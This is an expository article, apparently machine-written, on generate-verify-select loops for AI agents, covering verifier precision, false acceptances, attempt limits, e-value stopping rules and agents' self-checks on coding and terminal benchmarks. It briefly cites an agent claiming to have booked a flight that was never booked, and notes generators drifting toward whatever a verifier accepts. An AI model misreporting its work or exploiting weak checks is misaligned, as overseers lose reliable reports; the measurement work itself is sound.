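# Verification stages in generate-verify-select loops for AI agents

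## What a generate-verify-select loop is, and how to measure its verifier

In a generate-verify-select loop, an AI model makes several attempts at a task, a separate check evaluates them, and a rule determines which one to keep. Many AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser) contain such a loop. It is useful wherever checking an attempt takes less work than making a good one, which is often true in programming and sometimes in mathematics and machine-learning research.

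A generate-verify-select loop has three stages. A *generator*, usually a language model, produces *candidates*, such as programs, proofs or edits to a training script. A *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. A *selection* rule then uses those verdicts to determine what the system returns or builds on. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes generation as determining the available solutions and verification as determining which of them the system returns.

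The verifier nearly always stands in for the *ground truth*, the judgement the user cares about, which is usually slow, expensive or hidden. For example, a user may want a program that works on every input, but nobody can try every input while the loop runs. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives an example from protein design, where a fast structure predictor, ESMFold, screens candidates in place of the slower AlphaFold 3. A pass from ESMFold is evidence that AlphaFold 3 would agree, and the strength of that evidence depends on a few numbers that a developer can measure.

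### Three forms of the loop

The simplest form stops at the first pass.

```
repeat up to N times:
    c = generate(task)
    if verify(c) passes:
        return c
return nothing
```

The verifier only has to accept or reject each candidate, and the loop can end without accepting any. Many systems also return the failure message to the generator, so the second attempt is a repair of the first rather than a new independent sample.

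Best-of-N makes all the candidates first and compares them afterwards.

```
C = N candidates from generate(task)
return the c in C with the highest score(c)
```

This form always returns something, even when all N candidates are wrong.

The third form builds on its own results and keeps a change only if it beats the current best.

```
best = starting version
repeat:
    c = generate(a change to best)
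    if score(c) > score(best):
        best = c
return best
```

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, describe this form in "autoresearch", where an agent improves machine-learning code: it proposes a modification, runs a full training job, and reverts the change unless the metric improves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write out the rule for K proposals at a time. Every proposal and the current version answer the same n test items. The measured gain of proposal k is

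gain(k) = (1/n) × Σ ( r(proposal k, item) − r(current version, item) ),

where the sum runs over the n items and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loop commits the proposal with the largest gain if that gain is above zero, though the winner of such a contest has usually had some luck and its measured gain tends to be too high. Mistakes also cost more in this form. In the first two forms, a wrong candidate that slips through spoils one answer. Here it becomes the base for every later change.

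Language-model versions of the loop date from about 2020, when researchers first paired a model with a proof checker. Two more kinds of verifier followed in 2021. In July, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sampled 1,000 programs for each exercise in the APPS collection and discarded those that failed the three example tests in the problem statement. On introductory exercises, this filter raised the success rate of a single submission from 4.14% to 22.78%. In October, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model to estimate the probability that a worked solution to a school mathematics problem was right. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest estimate, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy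 rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, which they attributed to longer searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

### Accepting and ranking

The first form needs a verifier that judges each candidate alone, and best-of-N needs one that ranks candidates. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use "verification" only for accepting or rejecting a candidate against a standard of correctness, and call the other job ranking. Papers often use "verifier" for both, so it helps to check which one an author means, because the same verifier can be good at one job and poor at the other.

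*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) works out how accurate each selection rule is as N grows. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, it is right as often as the average accepted candidate. If it picks the candidate with the top score, it is right as often as candidates at the very top of the score range. Either rule can be more accurate. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the candidate scored highest by Weaver, a method that pools many weak verifiers, was right 86 to 93% of the time, while selection by yes-or-no verdicts from language models reached about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top-scored candidate was right about 43% of the time, while selection by a single yes-or-no verdict reached 46 to 49%.

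### Kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it examines | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Metric | One number from a run, such as a model's error on a data set | Everything the number leaves out, and whether a small gain is luck |
| Proof checker | Every logical step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
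| Model judge | The text of the candidate, sometimes with a record of how the agent made it | Faults that only appear on running it, and plausible errors |
| Agent with tools | The results of checks it chooses and runs | Anything its test environment cannot run, and requirements it misreads |
| Person | Meaning, purpose and quality, with expert knowledge | Volume: careful reading is slow and expensive |

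Of these, Stroebl and colleagues count only the proof checker as an *oracle*, a verifier that never passes a wrong candidate. They class tests and model judges as imperfect. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the practical trade-offs. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they fail valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and developers have to calibrate them against human graders.

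The guide also separates the *transcript*, the record of what an agent wrote and did, from the *outcome*, the state it left behind. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a judge that reads only the transcript can't catch this. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, Meiklejohn (2026) offers a more general practitioner's rule of thumb, informal but sensible: a check catches more when it works in a different medium from the work itself, for example by looking at a screenshot of a web page instead of rereading its code.

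A verifier that runs checks is also limited by what its environment can run. In one task in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the decisive check required an image-segmentation model that the environment could not run, so the verifier marked every candidate "unverified".

### Four outcomes and the worth of a pass

A yes-or-no check can end in four ways. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the rate at which the verifier accepts correct candidates, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The shares of all candidates are then:

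| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | correct acceptance: pt | false rejection: p(1 − t) |
| Candidate is wrong | false acceptance: f(1 − p) | correct rejection: (1 − f)(1 − p) |

A user of the loop sees only the accepted column. The worth of a pass is the share of that column that is correct, which is the verifier's *precision*:

precision = pt / (pt + f(1 − p)).

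A verifier's precision depends on p, even when t and f stay fixed. Suppose a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 checks 1,000 candidates. If p = 0.3, it accepts 270 of the 300 correct candidates and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so its precision is 270/340, or about 79%. If p = 0.01, as on a harder task where correct candidates are rare, it accepts 9 of the 10 correct candidates and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so its precision is 9/108, or about 8%.

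Written as odds, the formula shows where to spend effort:

precision / (1 − precision) = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

The verifier affects precision only through the ratio t/f, which is 9 here. In the hard case, raising t to 1, so that the verifier never rejects a correct candidate, increases precision from 8.3% to 9.2%. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 instead increases it to 48%. Getting back to 79% would require cutting f to about 0.0024.

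The same arithmetic applies to the third form of the loop if "correct" means "really better than the current version". Hu and Tang let small language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 *held-out* items, which the loop never used for its decisions. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, precision would be 27% at the low end of that range and 85% at the high end.

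Papers on verifiers use "false positive" in two senses. Statisticians call t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines them that way for verifiers. Iyengar follows this usage and finds that the false positive rate of a fixed set of programming tests rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, but they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 − precision. Hegazy and colleagues call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate.

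Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of f, wrong programs make up 12% of the weak model's passes and 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them pass the tests.

### Coverage against selected accuracy

It is tempting to answer a low success rate with more attempts. The chance that at least one of N independent candidates is correct, the *coverage*, is

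coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.05, generating fifty candidates instead of one raises coverage from 5% to 92%. But a candidate picked at random is still right only 5% of the time, however many there are.

Iyengar gives the exact success rate for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and counts an empty result as a failure. Write s = pt + f(1 − p) for the chance that the verifier accepts any given candidate. Then

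success = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. The first is the precision again. For p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 the formula gives:

| N | Coverage | Random pick | Random pick among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 32% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 5% | 32% |

The last column stops at the precision, and no number of further samples moves it.

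If a verifier never passes a wrong candidate (f = 0), its precision is 1, and false rejections only mean that more attempts are needed. Even with t as low as 0.5, about 101 samples reach the same 92% that a perfect verifier reaches with 50. This is why Stroebl and colleagues worry less about false rejections than about false acceptances. But the argument only holds if the system can make more than one attempt. Iyengar tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs reported in open-source software, and used a language model to judge each fix. When the agent made one attempt per bug and the system discarded fixes that the judge scored below 0.5, the share of resolved bugs fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the good fixes and the system had no other attempts to replace them.

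In practice, the gap between coverage and selected accuracy is large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then selected answers by majority vote or with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap on 164 short programming problems. A single attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, selecting the one to which the generator gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, while at least one attempt was correct on 77.5%.

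The coverage formula holds for one task at a time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in that mathematics set 27% of the time on average. Applying the formula to that average would give 96% coverage after ten tries, which would be right if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. To avoid this error, Chen and colleagues estimate coverage, which they call pass@k, separately for each task. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct sample.

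### Measuring t and f

Measuring a verifier requires candidates whose true status is known. Iyengar's method starts from a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 candidates per task, with the verifier's verdict and the ground truth for each. For one set of programming contests, he ran 80,403 programs twice, once against the public tests (the verifier) and once against the full set (the ground truth). Anthropic recommends a quicker test, which can be done before any such study. It involves writing one solution known to be right and seeing whether the verifier passes it. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, some tests required a script at a location that the task description never mentioned, so an agent could do the work correctly and still fail.

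Eight model judges checking answers to MATH-500 problems accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. The ratio t/f is 1.8, so with p = 0.3, a pass from such a judge raises the chance that an answer is right from 30% to only 44%.

Asking more judges does not reliably help. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for correct answers and 53.4% for wrong ones, which made the ratio of the two slightly worse. The judges often make the same mistakes, and a third of all the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final result by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates was too high, at 10 points, because it did not account for how their accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

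Both t and f depend on the generator as well as the verifier. On fixed tests, f rises as the generator gets stronger, so a developer who switches to a better model has to measure again. Resetting the threshold for each generator is a partial remedy for verifiers that give scores, but not for test suites, which have no threshold. Iyengar compared two Llama models and found that wrong answers from the stronger one passed a fixed threshold more often for 16 of 19 reward models. The pattern disappeared after he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

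All these formulas assume independent candidates. A generator that sees the verdicts on its earlier attempts breaks that assumption because it can shift towards whatever the verifier accepts, so a value of f measured on isolated candidates may be too low. Hegazy and colleagues therefore calibrate their stopping rule on complete past runs in which every proposal is labelled with the ground truth, so the data already reflect whatever the generator learned to exploit.

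## Writing code again and again until the tests pass

Programming suits the simplest form of the loop, which returns the first program that passes the tests. Tests take very little compute to run, so a model can make hundreds of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues tested in 2024 whether this would let a cheap model catch up with an expensive one. Their argument does not depend on the models they used, which are long out of date.

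### Weak tests set a ceiling

The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, and MBPP, a larger collection of simple programming tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. The tests that came with each problem were the verifier. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many more tests. A false acceptance was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

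One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also truncated each number to an integer, so 2.5 came back as 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other wrongly accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The extended tests also had faults. On 28 MBPP problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. This happened mainly because the code that compared outputs crashed on very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues dropped these problems so that correct programs would not be counted as wrong.

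The precision of the tests, averaged over problems, is a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise, and it was lower for weaker models. So a weak model can never match a single attempt by a strong one if

accuracy of one strong attempt > precision of the weak model's passes.

If a strong model solves 90% of problems on the first try and only 85% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model can't match it even with unlimited computing power. Many of the weaker models in the study were in this position relative to GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems that remained after exclusions, and on 128 of 321 MBPP problems.

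Incorrect programs that passed the tests also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. These instructions were to use a naming style, keep to a maximum line length or comment every line, and no test checked for them.

### The best number of attempts

A real loop needs a limit on attempts, and a wrong program that passes the tests can do harm, such as by putting a hidden bug into a product. To measure the trade-off, Stroebl and colleagues gave the loop 1 point for returning a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty for returning a wrong one. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. For each attempt limit up to 200, they replayed the stored HumanEval programs in 1,000 random orders and averaged the score.

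The best limit on the number of attempts was usually small, even though the experiment did not count computing time against the loop. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, so the user would do better not to run the loop.

Code that passes on a later attempt is much more likely to be wrong, even though each attempt is a fresh sample and the tests never change. Easy problems pass after an attempt or two, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where nearly everything the model writes is wrong.

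A simple example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with only 2% correct. The tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. A correct program that passes earns a reward of 1, a wrong one that passes earns −1, and a program that fails earns 0. On an easy task, one attempt produces a correct pass 80% of the time and a wrong pass 2% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.78. On a hard task, it produces a correct pass 2% of the time and a wrong pass 9.8% of the time, for an expected reward of −0.078. The average expected reward across all tasks is 0.35. The agent tries again only if the first attempt fails the tests, which happens on 18% of easy tasks and 88% of hard ones.

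| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Wrong programs among new passes | Reward if the loop stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 83% | 36% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 96% | 65% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 99% | 79% | 0.34 |
| No limit | – | – | 0.15 |

With more attempts, the share of tasks with a correct program keeps rising, from 41% after one attempt to 57% without a limit, but the share with a wrong program rises from 6% to 43%. Counting only the correct programs would hide the second increase.

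The table can also be used to decide when to stop. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worth making only if less than 1/(1 + c) of the programs that pass on that attempt are wrong. With c = 1 the limit is 50%, so the loop should stop after two attempts. With c = 4 it is 20%, which allows one attempt. With c = 8 it is 11%, and even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

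If the tests pass only 1% of wrong programs instead of 10%, a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 1, every further attempt then raises the reward, which climbs from 0.40 after one attempt to 0.67 with no limit on attempts. The best number of attempts therefore depends mainly on how the tests perform on the hardest tasks, which a developer who measures f on an average task won't see.

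A single limit for all tasks is also crude. If the loop could identify the hard tasks, it would skip them and keep trying on the easy ones, for a reward of 0.48. A limit on attempts works because a run of failures suggests that the task is hard.

Stroebl and colleagues built a two-level model of the same kind, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks were easy, Llama was right on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% at hard ones, and a quarter of wrong programs passed the tests. For penalties between 0.7 and 2, the best limit was at most three attempts. With a penalty of 10, the best limit was zero for almost every model they examined. Code Llama and Cohere's Command models were an exception that they could not explain. These models' share of wrong passes grew only slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the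 penalty was low.

Iyengar shows that these effects are small when N × f is small. After N attempts, the success rate is at most N × f below what the same loop would reach with tests that never passed a wrong program. If f is 0.001, ten attempts lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. The contest problems he studied were closer to this case, because their public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. In simulations with the largest budget, stopping at the first pass and giving the unused attempts to unsolved problems raised the success rate from 15.3% to 16.0%. In the two-level example above, those extra attempts would mostly have added wrong programs.

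Extra attempts also have limited value when a verifier ranks candidates instead of passing or failing them. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers and plotted the accuracy of the top-scored answer against the number of answers sampled. The median curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by ten answers. The paper warns against choosing a number of samples from such a curve by eye, since the number that looks best often does so partly by chance. For a benchmark of 100 questions, a standard statistical design would need 192,000 generated answers to estimate the whole curve up to 64 samples to within about three percentage points, while the paper's method needed 79,133.

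### Newer models and real repositories

The closest thing to a re-test on 2026 models had more encouraging results. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-priced models 100 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Each model wrote two programs per problem, and the loop kept the one that passed more of the examples printed in the problem, or the earlier one in a tie. Hidden tests then determined whether the chosen program was correct. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, answered each problem once.

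| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with two | Cost per problem, one / two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% | 1.3 / 2.7 cents |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 97% | 2.5 / 5.2 cents |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87% | 91% | 3.9 / 7.5 cents |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76% | 82% | 1.9 / 3.8 cents |
| GLM-5 | 66% | 81% | 10.3 / 21.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | – | 2.8 cents |

Across all five models, the second attempt turned 31 failures into successes and no successes into failures. GPT-OSS-120B started slightly behind Opus and finished slightly ahead, though at nearly twice the price. This is consistent with the ceiling, which only limits a weak model when its passing programs are less reliable than the strong model's first attempt. For these models, passing the contest examples seems to be good enough evidence of correctness that two attempts stay well below the ceiling. Most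 of the gain came from the second attempt. With three programs per problem, the same rule found 453 correct answers out of 500, compared with 450 with two. Three attempts are too few to show what would happen after a hundred.

Tests from real software projects are a weaker check. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, where the tests come from the code change that originally fixed each bug. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to rule out every wrong alternative. Yu and colleagues used language models to strengthen the tests. They first added tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. Then they generated plausible wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to reject them.

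The 30 top-ranked agents produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one case, a fix had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 fixes passed even though they would have failed with a password stored as a number.

Under the new tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The original scores of the top four agents were within two points of each other. The new tests rejected between about 16% and 21% of each agent's passes, with the largest share rejected for the agent in first place. So among the top agents, a slightly higher score did not indicate more reliable passes.

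That 80% depends on what counts as wrong. Three language models voted on whether each alternative fix was equivalent to the original, and some maintainers would probably accept a fix that breaks only on a numeric password. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected many that passed the automated tests, but they also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. Human review is therefore a noisy ground truth too, and it penalises poor code quality as well as errors.

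The same problem occurs in mathematics. The usual automatic check compares only the final answer, so Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions to competition problems step by step in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They found solutions with a right answer but a faulty argument for every model and problem set tested, and neither more samples nor a more elaborate search made these noticeably rarer. More checks of the same kind may not help either. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote its own tests from a false premise, and going from 5 tests to 30 barely reduced the number of wrong selections.

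### Stopping with a known error rate

A fixed limit on attempts is a guess about when passes stop being trustworthy. Hegazy and colleagues replace this guess with a statistical rule that also applies when the generator learns from the verifier's feedback. The user picks an error limit α, say 10%. After each round, the rule determines which proposals to accept so that the share of wrong ones among those accepted stays below α on average. It relies on past runs labelled with the ground truth, because a new run provides only the verifier's scores.

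The rule measures evidence with *e-values*. An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. It works like the payout on a one-pound bet that the proposal is right, at odds that are fair if it is wrong. Take a verifier that passes 90% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones. Let a pass pay 0.9/0.1 = 9 pounds, and a fail pay 0.1/0.9, or about 11 pence. On a wrong proposal, the bet pays on average

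0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 1,

so the bettor makes no profit. On a correct proposal the average payout is about 8.1. A large payout is therefore evidence that the proposal is correct, and a wrong proposal can reach 20 or more at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would be above 1.

The payout for a pass is t/f, the ratio that multiplies the odds in the precision formula. In a real loop, nobody knows this ratio for each round, especially if the generator is getting better at passing the verifier. Hegazy and colleagues instead use past runs to set fair odds. Suppose that by round 20, nine past proposals have been wrong. The new proposal is shuffled in with them, and a bettor who sees only the ten scores divides one pound among the proposals, guessing which is new. The bet pays ten times the amount placed on the new proposal. If that proposal is also wrong, it is the same kind as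 the other nine and equally likely to be in any position, so the average payout is one pound however the bettor divides the money.

A good bettor puts more money on scores that are typical of correct proposals. Suppose a score like the new one is four times as common among correct proposals as among wrong ones, and the same ratios for the nine old proposals add up to 6. The e-value is then

10 × 4 / (4 + 6) = 4.

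These ratios are estimates from the past runs. Poor estimates make the e-values less informative, but the odds stay fair.

The loop now needs a rule for accepting proposals over many rounds, since a long run gives wrong proposals many chances to look good. The authors use a method called online e-BH, which divides the error allowance among the rounds. Round s gets a share γ_s, and the shares add up to 1. The method accepts every proposal s whose e-value E_s satisfies

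E_s ≥ 1 / (α × γ_s × k),

where k is the largest number for which at least k proposals meet the condition. With ten rounds, equal shares and α = 0.2, a single proposal needs an e-value of 50, but two proposals need only 25 each. If the first three e-values are 30, 3 and 28, the loop accepts nothing after round 1. After round 3 it accepts the first and third proposals together.

When the rule has accepted k proposals, each wrong one adds 1/k to the share of wrong acceptances. Because the rule accepted that proposal, 1/k is at most α × γ_s × E_s. The share of wrong acceptances is therefore at most α times the sum of γ_s × E_s over the wrong proposals. Each of those e-values averages at most 1 and the γ_s add up to 1, so the share averages at most α. Averages add up whether or not the rounds are independent, so the generator may adapt to earlier verdicts in any way.

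The guarantee keeps the average error rate across all runs at or below α, and a run that accepts nothing counts as free of errors. The error rate among accepted results can therefore be higher than α. If α is 10% and only half the runs return a result, up to 20% of those results could be wrong.

The unadjusted rule is also very cautious. Hegazy and colleagues tried it on an artificial problem with 50 rounds, 100 past runs for computing e-values, and equal shares. With α = 0.1, accepting a single proposal requires an e-value of 500, but 100 past runs can't produce one above 101. They therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can safely loosen the thresholds. A looser threshold can raise the share of wrong acceptances or lower it, for example by letting in more correct proposals, so their procedure keeps only settings that would meet the limit whatever happened in the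 new run. In the artificial problem, the verifier's reward gradually shifted from the right target to a neighbouring one, which made high scores less meaningful later in a run. With a 10% limit, the loosened rule produced 8.2% wrong acceptances.

The more realistic test was to design a protein that holds a short fragment in a fixed shape. In each of 30 rounds, a generator proposed eight protein shapes, and another program suggested eight amino-acid sequences for each. ESMFold, the low-compute verifier, predicted how all 64 sequences would fold. Its score rewarded confident predictions and penalised differences from the intended shape, most heavily in the fragment. Half of the next round's proposals started from a half-finished version of the top-scoring design and half from scratch, so the search depended closely on ESMFold's scores.

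The researchers then used AlphaFold 3, the compute-intensive check, to test each round's winner. A design counted as correct if AlphaFold 3's prediction matched the fragment to within 0.75 ångströms and the rest of the intended shape to within 1.5 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and if confidence in the prediction was also high. The researchers made 300 runs with each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. They treated each run in turn as new, hid its labels, and used 199 of the other runs to compute e-values and 100 to loosen the thresholds.

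They tried error limits from 5% to 20%, and stopped after one, five or ten accepted designs. The share of wrong acceptances was much the same for all three stopping points, so users can ask for ten designs instead of one without a noticeable loss of reliability. Raising the limit increased both the share of wrong acceptances and the number of designs returned, so users can trade reliability for quantity. The test doesn't show whether these results hold for real proteins, since AlphaFold 3 is itself a predictor and nobody made the designs in a laboratory.

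The method also assumes that past and new runs have the same generator, the same verifier and the same mix of tasks. The protein test met this assumption easily because its 300 design problems came from only ten benchmark tasks, each with 30 different lengths for the surrounding protein. Every "new" run therefore had 29 closely related runs among the others. How the rule would perform on an unfamiliar fragment is unknown. A software team that changed models would need a new set of labelled runs, which in the protein test took about 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions for each generator.

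## Agents that check their own work before finishing

In the coding loops above, someone else supplied the tests. An agent working at a command line often has no supplied tests, so it chooses its own checks, reads the results and decides when the task is finished. This is *self-verification*, and it makes one model both the generator and a large part of the verifier. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well self-verification works for ten models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

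### Finding the first complete candidate

The benchmark has 89 tasks. In each, the agent gets a written instruction and a working terminal, and an official evaluator inspects the final state of the machine. In one task, the agent must fill in the missing steps of a proof that n + m = m + n, written in the proof language Coq. In one run, the model GLM-5.2 filled the gaps, ran the compiler, got an error message, rewrote the faulty step and compiled the file successfully.

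The final grade shows only that the run succeeded. To judge the agent's check, Luo and colleagues also needed to know whether the proof was correct before the agent tested it. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the command after which a complete candidate first existed, even if it was flawed. They also labelled the first round of checks on that candidate as exposing an error, showing no error or giving no usable result. The researchers settled most disagreements by majority vote. They then replayed the recorded commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official evaluator there. In the Coq example, the evaluator failed the first proof, so the compiler's message had exposed a real error.

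Replay gave a valid verdict for 98% of the 2,549 submitted runs. The labels are less certain, since the three models got the whole label right 77 to 87% of the time on 20 hand-checked runs. The official evaluator is also an imperfect ground truth because some Terminal-Bench checks have defects.

### What a passed self-check is worth

All ten models ran in the same simple agent program and had no instructions to verify their work, but they still checked 99.5% of complete candidates. On average, the checks exposed an error in 61% of wrong candidates, and 93% of the error signals were right. Correct candidates passed 90% of the time, but only 52% of the candidates that passed were correct.

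The precision formula shows why. Here t is 0.90 and f is about 0.39, the share of wrong candidates that the checks missed. Putting the unrounded averages into the odds form gives

0.515 / 0.485 = (p / (1 − p)) × (0.9025 / 0.3857),

so p / (1 − p) is about 0.45 and p is about 0.31. In other words, roughly 31% of first candidates were correct. This is approximate because each figure is an average over ten models, and averages of ratios don't fit together exactly. The same calculation from the error signals gives 33%. Luo and colleagues measured the share directly by replay and got 31.9%.

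A pass therefore raised the chance that a candidate was correct from about 32% to 52%, which is still too low to justify stopping work.

| Model | First candidates correct | Wrong candidates caught | Passes that were correct | Caught errors repaired | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
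| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

The strongest models caught a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest one did, which matches Iyengar's finding for fixed programming tests. This may be because strong models fix the obvious errors while building a candidate, leaving the subtle ones for the check. Candidates that passed the check were still more likely to be correct when they came from strong models, because more of those models' candidates were correct to begin with.

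### Detection against repair

On average, agents repaired 49% of the errors that their checks exposed. Across the ten models, the repair rate has a 0.98 correlation with final success, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that recovery matters a great deal. It probably does, but better models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation alone can't show that repair is what limits success.

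Multiplying the rates for each model shows which step leaves more errors unfixed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the first check missed an error in about 27% of all first candidates, and in another 47% it caught an error that the agent never repaired. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 26% and 6%. The small model would therefore gain most from better repair, and the large one from better detection.

An error counts as caught if it appears in the check's output, even if the agent ignores it. Some of the repairs may therefore have failed because the agent did not read the output.

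The 52% figure also covers only the first round of checks. The success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first candidate and the end of the run. Fixing errors found in the first round accounts for about 19 of those points, and most of the rest presumably came from later checks.

An agent's last check before finishing may be worth much less than its first. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, and the agents never saw the results. The agents ran tests of some kind before 97% of about 55,000 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests.

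These results make sense if the agent uses its own checks to guide its revisions. By the time it submits, it would have fixed many of the errors those checks can detect, and most of the remaining errors would be ones they miss. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, reports a similar result. In stages where some runs ended with a passing self-test and others with a failing one, runs with a passing self-test met the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for runs with a failing one.

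Missed errors also damage later work. Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests from two starting points. The models failed 6 to 14% of the time when they started from the human developers' code, and 22 to 29% of the time when they started from their own code with an unnoticed error in it.

The researchers then tested repair separately from detection. After an agent missed an error, they told it only that verification had failed and gave it one round to fix the code. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of the errors. Giving two of them the same bare message for up to eight rounds raised their repair rate from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. In a full run with ten models, one such message after each failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

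More detailed feedback only helps if it is correct. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes a test, the system locks the test, and a second agent repairs the code against it. Strong tests improved the repairs, but weak ones could make them worse.

### Training on the student's own candidates

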